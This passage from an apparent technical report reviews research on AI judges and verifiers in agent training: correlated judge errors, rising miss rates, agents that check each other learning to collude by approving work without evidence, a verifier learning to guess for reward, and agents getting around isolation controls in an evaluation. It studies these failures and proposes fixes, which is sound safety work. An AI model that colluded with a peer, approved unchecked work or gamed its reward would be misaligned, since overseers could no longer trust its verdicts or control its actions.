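| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight judges | 5 models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *SynthAVE* is more encouraging, since its panel outperformed every individual judge.

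The evidence is mixed on whether models from different families share fewer errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found that correlation was higher within families than between them on one dataset, but slightly lower on another. Their three frontier judges came from different companies and were each right 91 to 93% of the time, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

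Some of those shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error. This matters most for judges with few errors of their own. Hossain and colleagues showed that adding label errors barely changes the correlation, but they used the less accurate open-weight judges for that check. Their adjustment for difficulty also made little difference.

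Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with the open-weight judges (a correlation of 0.07). Combining six frontier judges with five open-weight ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone were right 93.3% of the time. A weaker judge adds new errors as well as independence, so a designer should test how it changes the panel's miss rate before adding it.

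### Errors that repeat within a GRPO group

A related problem arises with only one verifier, because the attempts in a GRPO group tend to look alike. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small Qwen model answer each maths question eight times, producing 24,998 groups. Simple programs compared the final answers with the known ones. Such programs typically err by rejecting a right answer written in an unusual form.

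The verifier's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight attempts provided about as much information about those errors as 1.7 independent attempts would. The correlation was near zero for answers with units but 0.69 for answers with square roots. In an unfinished run with a larger model, the overall correlation was 0.66.

Xin doesn't separate the effect of similar answers from the effect of shared difficulty. If a verifier makes many errors on some questions and few on others, its errors will cluster within groups even if the attempts are otherwise independent. Either way, the designer can't assume that a verifier's mistakes average out within a group, and adding verifiers won't make the attempts less alike.

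All four guides for undoing the migration may omit the same instructions. If the judge never detects the omission, training won't correct it, and a guide that included the missing instructions would earn no extra credit.

### Stronger policies and errors that persist

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured the miss rate directly. In the money-saving arrangement they studied, a cheap student model answers each question, a verifier model checks the answer, and a stronger teacher model replaces any answer the verifier rejects. The researchers used maths problems with known answers but hid those answers from the verifier, so they could count the errors it missed.

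With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, the miss rate on school-level problems was 12% for a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% for one with 14 billion. The rate levelled off among the three largest students. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to a capability gap. A stronger student makes subtler errors, they argue, so a fixed verifier catches fewer of them even if the two models share no particular weakness. The larger students also solved more of the easy problems, so their remaining errors may have come from harder ones.

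A higher miss rate is another reason to repeat the measurement during training. It doesn't necessarily mean more false acceptances, because a stronger student makes fewer errors.

Better verifiers caught more errors. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of a 7-billion-parameter student's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 missed about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the right ones.

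#### A dashboard that shows 3%

Rajput and colleagues also trained the student on the teacher's replacements, hoping it would need fewer corrections each round. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the verifier's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The training made the student worse, but the verifier's figures did not show it. These figures come from one training run, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

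They conjecture that errors would remain even after successful training, because the student learns only from rejected answers and nothing directly corrects the errors that the verifier accepts. If the student starts with 30% wrong answers and the verifier misses 60% of those, the final error rate would settle at up to about 18% under this conjecture. General improvement could bring it lower.

The real experiments couldn't test this because the student never improved. In a simulation where the student did improve, delivered errors fell from 33% to 25% and stayed there, while a perfect verifier brought them to zero. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that some floor follows almost automatically from the simulation's design. The floor was higher, at 30%, when they also trained the student on answers the verifier had accepted.

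That second version is closer to milestone rewards, because GRPO can reinforce a false completion that the judge accepts. A milestone agent could therefore do worse than the conjecture predicts. The experiments with frozen judges showed this risk, since false acceptances rose during training.

Four simulated verifiers with separate blind spots lowered the floor from 25% to 14%. But the researchers designed the simulation to keep those blind spots separate, and the studies of real judges suggest that they would overlap more in practice.

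### A test for shared errors

A designer can measure these effects before choosing a judge and again during training. Measuring them requires planted errors, real errors from the policy and a trusted check hidden from the judges.

**Planting known errors.** The designer copies completed milestones that have passed the trusted check and introduces one error into each copy. For example, the designer might remove the instructions for restoring the database from an undo guide, or change a login log to show a reply from the old service. The test set also includes unaltered milestones to measure wrong rejections. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) did something similar with maths answers and found that verifiers accepted 16% of those that were off by one. The paper warns that an overall rate can combine defects that need different fixes, so the designer should report each kind of planted error separately.

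**Collecting real errors.** Planted errors can be easier to detect than real ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model that accepted only 2% of artificially corrupted answers and another verifier that accepted 34% of wrong answers to a maths benchmark. The models and datasets differ, so the gap doesn't show how much harder real errors are to detect, but it is a good reason to measure detection of both kinds. The designer should sample the policy's claims at random before any judge filters them, then label them with the trusted check, because a sample of only rejected claims would omit every error the judge misses.

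**Score the same claims with several judges.** These should include the policy's starting weights, a relative and at least one model from another family, all with the same question and evidence. A high miss rate for a relative could just mean that it is a poor judge, so the test also needs errors from a model unrelated to any of the judges. Suppose the miss rates are:

| Judge | On the policy's errors | On the unrelated model's errors |
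|---|---|---|
| From the policy's family | 40% | 25% |
| From another family | 30% | 25% |

Both judges catch the unrelated model's errors at the same rate. For the policy's errors, the outside judge's rate is 5 points lower and the related judge's is 15 points lower, so about 10 points of the related judge's drop appear to come from belonging to the same model family as the policy.

Detecting a difference of that size takes many wrong claims. With 100 wrong claims, a measured miss rate of 40% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, and with 400, by about 5. If 30% of claims are wrong, finding 400 wrong ones means labelling about 1,330. For undo guides, that labelling would take engineers more than 440 hours, so the login milestone, with its automatic hidden tests, is a better place to start.

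The designer should also count how often judges miss the same wrong claim. If two judges each miss 40 of 400 wrong claims and both miss 22 of them, the joint miss rate is 5.5% and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Hossain and colleagues show that average correlation can fall while majority votes become less reliable, when the errors are concentrated in a few judges. Joint misses under the actual voting rule are therefore more informative than the average correlation.

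**Repeat the test as the policy trains.** Each round needs fresh claims from the current policy. The results might look like this:

| | Step 0 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Miss rate on those claims | 10% | 60% |
| Wrong claims rejected, as a share of all claims | 27% | 4% |
| False acceptances, as a share of all claims | 3% | 6% |

The policy has improved, and the errors that the judge can see have almost disappeared. But false acceptances have doubled.

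If the miss rate rises only for the training judge, the policy has probably learned that judge's weaknesses, and a different judge may help. If it rises for every judge, the remaining errors may be subtler, or the judges may all miss the same kinds of error. Switching to another model is then unlikely to help much, and the designer needs a program or a person to check the milestone.

The planted errors should stay the same throughout training. A frozen judge should miss about as many of them at step 300 as at step 0, and a change would suggest a fault in the software around it. If the verifier trains alongside the policy, a rising miss rate on the planted errors means the verifier has become more lenient, possibly because the two have learned to approve each other's work.

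## When agents that check each other learn to approve without evidence

A verifier may approve work it could easily have recognised as bad, because it didn't look. Suppose the designer runs two migration agents and has each one check the other's milestones. If most claims are true, each agent can learn that approving is usually safe and stop asking for proof. This can happen even if the agents don't share blind spots and neither intends to deceive.

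### A game in which the evidence can't arrive

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) built a game that produces this behaviour, in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two agents that run on the same model play ten episodes, each with these steps:

1. Each agent solves its own task, such as deciding whether a program has a bug. The software records all its tool calls in a log.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
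3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule lets it accept only on the basis of the other agent's complete log.
4. Both agents learn their reward and whether their verdicts were right. Each writes a private note, which it keeps for later episodes.

The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages can carry only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives. An agent that follows the rule must therefore reject every time. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

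According to Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, 93.6% of the interactions in the original study, across ten models, included such unsupported mutual acceptance. They also calculated how many individual episodes were collusive, using the published records for ten of the study's 50 task sequences:

| Model | Collusive episodes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
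| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86% |

Collusion never appeared in the first episode. The agents understood the rule and followed it, then abandoned it as the game went on.

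### Why following the rule pays badly

In this game, a verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the other agent's work is correct. If that work is correct with probability *p*, an agent without the log can expect 10*p* points for accepting and 10(1 − *p*) for rejecting. The Qwen3.6 agents solve about 87% of their tasks, so accepting without the log earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting, as the rule requires, earns 1.3.

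All of this feedback is accurate, yet it penalises an agent for refusing to approve work it hasn't checked. When a verifier trains against a policy, trusted labels instead correct the verifier's false approvals.

The model's weights don't change during the game, so the agents learn only from what they remember. After feedback marked several of its rejections as wrong, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. In the published records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without evidence. When an agent had been rejecting, it accepted next time in 63.8% of cases after writing such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

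Gemma 4 31B colluded far less than the Qwen model despite facing almost the same odds, so the incentive can't fully explain the collusion. Models evidently differ in how readily they prioritize the reward over the rule.

#### A penalty that has to keep growing

The designer could add a penalty for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Luo and colleagues analyse a reward of 1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong rejection and −(1 + λ) for a wrong acceptance, where λ is the extra penalty. Without the log, the expected rewards are

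accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

Rejecting is better only if

λ > (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*)

| Share of the peer's work that is correct | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty has to grow as agents improve because it applies only when the other agent is wrong, which happens less often. Meanwhile, a cautious verifier loses reward on more and more correct work. GRPO would probably weaken such a rare penalty further, as it does with audit penalties.

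A penalty for accepting without the log avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the guess was right. In the original game, any such penalty above 10(2*p* − 1) points makes rejection the better choice. This threshold is 7.4 points at *p* = 0.87 and never more than 10.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, makes the reward depend on whether the log arrived:

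| Complete log received? | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | right | +1 |
| yes | wrong | −1 |
| no | reject | 0 |
| no | accept | −1 |

A simple program decides whether the log arrived. It cuts the log into 50-character pieces and requires at least 99% of them to appear word for word in the messages. The agents still receive the original game's feedback, even when it marks their correct refusals as wrong. Only the reward used to update the weights is different.

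PROVE also gives each model call its own reward. A message receives the average reward of the two verdicts in that episode, and a private note receives the reward of the agent's next verdict. Calls for the agent's own task receive +1 if the agent's answer is correct and −1 if not. GRPO then compares each call with the corresponding call in other attempts at the same task sequence.

Suppose the log never arrives in any of four attempts. Three attempts contain one unsupported acceptance each and the fourth contains two, so their total rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −2. If GRPO used only these totals, it would give every call in the first three attempts an advantage of +0.58, including the unsupported acceptances. PROVE compares each acceptance with the verdicts at the same point in the other attempts, and gives the acceptance a negative advantage if any of those verdicts was a rejection.

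Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. They tested it on ten unseen task sequences over the full ten episodes. The share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. That is no detectable change, although the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0.

Rewarding the task calls seems to have protected the agents' performance on the tasks. After four training updates, a version without those rewards solved 80.8% of tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method. Training only the reviewing role can therefore make the working role perform worse when both use the same weights.

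The trained agent also remained cautious when paired with an untrained agent, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. But the untrained agents in these pairs still accepted without the log 69.0% of the time.

#### What the string check leaves out

These results come from one model in one game, and the headline figure comes from a version of the game where the right verdict is always to reject. A verifier that rejects everything catches all the faulty work, but it also rejects the 87% that is correct.

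Luo and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the log could be sent. Going by their figures, the trained agents in that version rejected 13 of 28 faulty pieces of work, compared with 8 of 26 for the untrained agents. The improvement is much smaller than the fall in collusion suggests, and the samples are too small to conclude much more.

One reason may be that the program confirms only that the log arrived, not that the verifier read it. PROVE removes the incentive to accept without the log, but once the log has arrived, a verifier that accepts without reading it still earns an average reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 0.74 at *p* = 0.87.

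The method also needs a rule whose evidence a program can confirm, such as "the complete log arrived". Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't cover evidence that takes judgement to assess, so it wouldn't work for a rule such as "the guide explains how to undo the migration".

### Removing the reward or replacing the partner

A designer who discovers collusion in a running system might stop the reward or bring in a new verifier. Cahyono (2026) tested both in *Sticky Collusion*, using a shorter version of the game with only code-checking tasks. He let pairs of agents play until both had accepted without the log in two episodes, saved their memories, and resumed the same 45 histories under different conditions. The table shows the share of collusive episodes after each change.

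| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for each unsupported acceptance, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| the same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

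The reward started the collusion, but the agents' memories sustained it. Pairs that never received a reward didn't collude. Deleting only the private notes left collusion at 66 to 100%, so the notes weren't needed to sustain it, although they had seemed important at the start.

The unexplained penalty may have had a weak effect because rejecting scored more than accepting only when the other agent's work was wrong, and the agents had just four episodes in which to notice this. When the work was correct, the penalty exactly cancelled the 10 points for a right verdict, so accepting and rejecting both scored zero.

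Cahyono also looked for deception in a small test with GPT-6-Luna. After the verdicts, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived. If an agent honestly answered "no", its partner lost 10 points. The colluding agents had relaxed a rule and accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, but none of their 60 answers falsely claimed that the log had arrived. Asking a verifier what evidence it had may therefore expose approval without evidence, at least when the answer doesn't affect the verifier's own reward.

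#### A fresh verifier learns the same habit

Cahyono replaced a partner by wiping one agent's memory and leaving the other's intact. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted without the log, so the pair no longer colluded. The old agent still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

While the reward was still in place, the new agent also began by rejecting, but it soon learned to accept. Within five episodes, the agents were colluding again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, this happened in 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively, so an experienced partner sped up collusion. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run either way.

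Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs that paired an old agent with a replacement from another developer. Errors may be less correlated between models from different families, but the replacement faces the same incentive.

In a milestone system, the designer should therefore change the verifier's reward before replacing the verifier. A frozen judge that grades every attempt with a fresh prompt has no memory from which to pick up the habit of approving without evidence. But if the verifier's weights are being trained, training can instill the habit in the weights, and clearing the verifier's context won't remove it. The designer would presumably have to return to an earlier version of the weights.

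The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow by lifting the message limit. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never accepted it. Designers should give a milestone verifier direct access to the logs and the running service, so that it doesn't depend on what the policy sends.

### Paying a milestone verifier for evidence

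A verifier can also learn to guess when it trains alone. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge competition programs by running its own tests. In a trial run that rewarded only correct verdicts, the model's average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56 and 58%. Because about 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn most of the reward by favouring "reject".

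Training a verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong examples reduces the reward it can get by guessing the more common verdict. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) balances its training data for this reason, and *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports reward hacking when about 75% of the examples were wrong. But a guess on balanced data still earns half the reward on average, and balancing doesn't reward the verifier for examining the evidence.

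Deng and colleagues instead reward the verifier for evidence. It receives 0.05 for a correct rejection and another 0.75 if it supplies an input that makes the program fail, with smaller rewards for steps such as producing a valid input. After training, it found a working counterexample for 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6%, and its verdicts on a mixed set of programs were right 87.4% of the time, up from 71.4%.

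This reward still gives a verifier the full 1.0 for correctly accepting a program without evidence, because no single test can prove a program correct. That does limited harm when 85% of the programs are faulty, since a verifier that accepts everything averages only 0.15. If 90% of milestone claims were true, accepting everything would average 0.90. A milestone verifier therefore needs to supply evidence for its approvals as well as its rejections.

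For the undo guide, the verifier could follow the instructions on a copy of the migrated service and submit a record of the commands it ran. A program would repeat the commands on a fresh copy and check that the old service answers requests again. During training, the verifier would be paid as follows:

| Verdict | Evidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| approve or reject | a record that the program can reproduce | +1 if the engineers' test agrees, −1 if it doesn't |
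| reject | none | 0 |
| approve | none | −1, even if the guide works |

The verifier has to do the work to produce this record, whereas it could cite a log without reading it. But a capable verifier might fill in a missing instruction from its own knowledge and restore the service anyway, so engineers would need to look for commands that aren't in the guide. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a similar system that attaches checks and supporting files to each verdict so that others can replay and challenge it.

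The record must also come from software that neither the policy nor the verifier can alter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a July 2026 evaluation got around controls meant to isolate them. It lists reward hacking, unauthorised communication and agents adopting each other's goals among the causes.

#### When checking costs something

Gathering evidence takes time and computation, so a designer may want to limit it. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a verifier for agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives a higher reward for a correct verdict reached without further probing. This saves effort when the existing record is enough, but it could encourage guessing when almost every claim is true.

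Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) analyse this conflict in *It Takes Two*, a study of blockchains where participants check each other's computations. If the incentives work so well that nobody cheats, a verifier that pays for its own checks does best by reporting success without checking. Once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again. They prove that no reward scheme can make it stable for everyone to always behave honestly when an honest check costs something and always returns "success".

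One remedy is to plant known errors for verifiers to find. Suppose a milestone verifier earns 1 for each correct verdict, a thorough check always gives the right answer but reduces its net reward by *c*, and 95% of the policy's claims are true. Approving everything earns 0.95 per claim on average, so checking earns more only if *c* is below 0.05. If the designer replaces 20% of the claims with false ones, approving everything earns 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and checking earns more whenever *c* is below 0.24. The planted claims have to look like the policy's own mistakes, because otherwise the verifier can learn to check only the claims that look planted.
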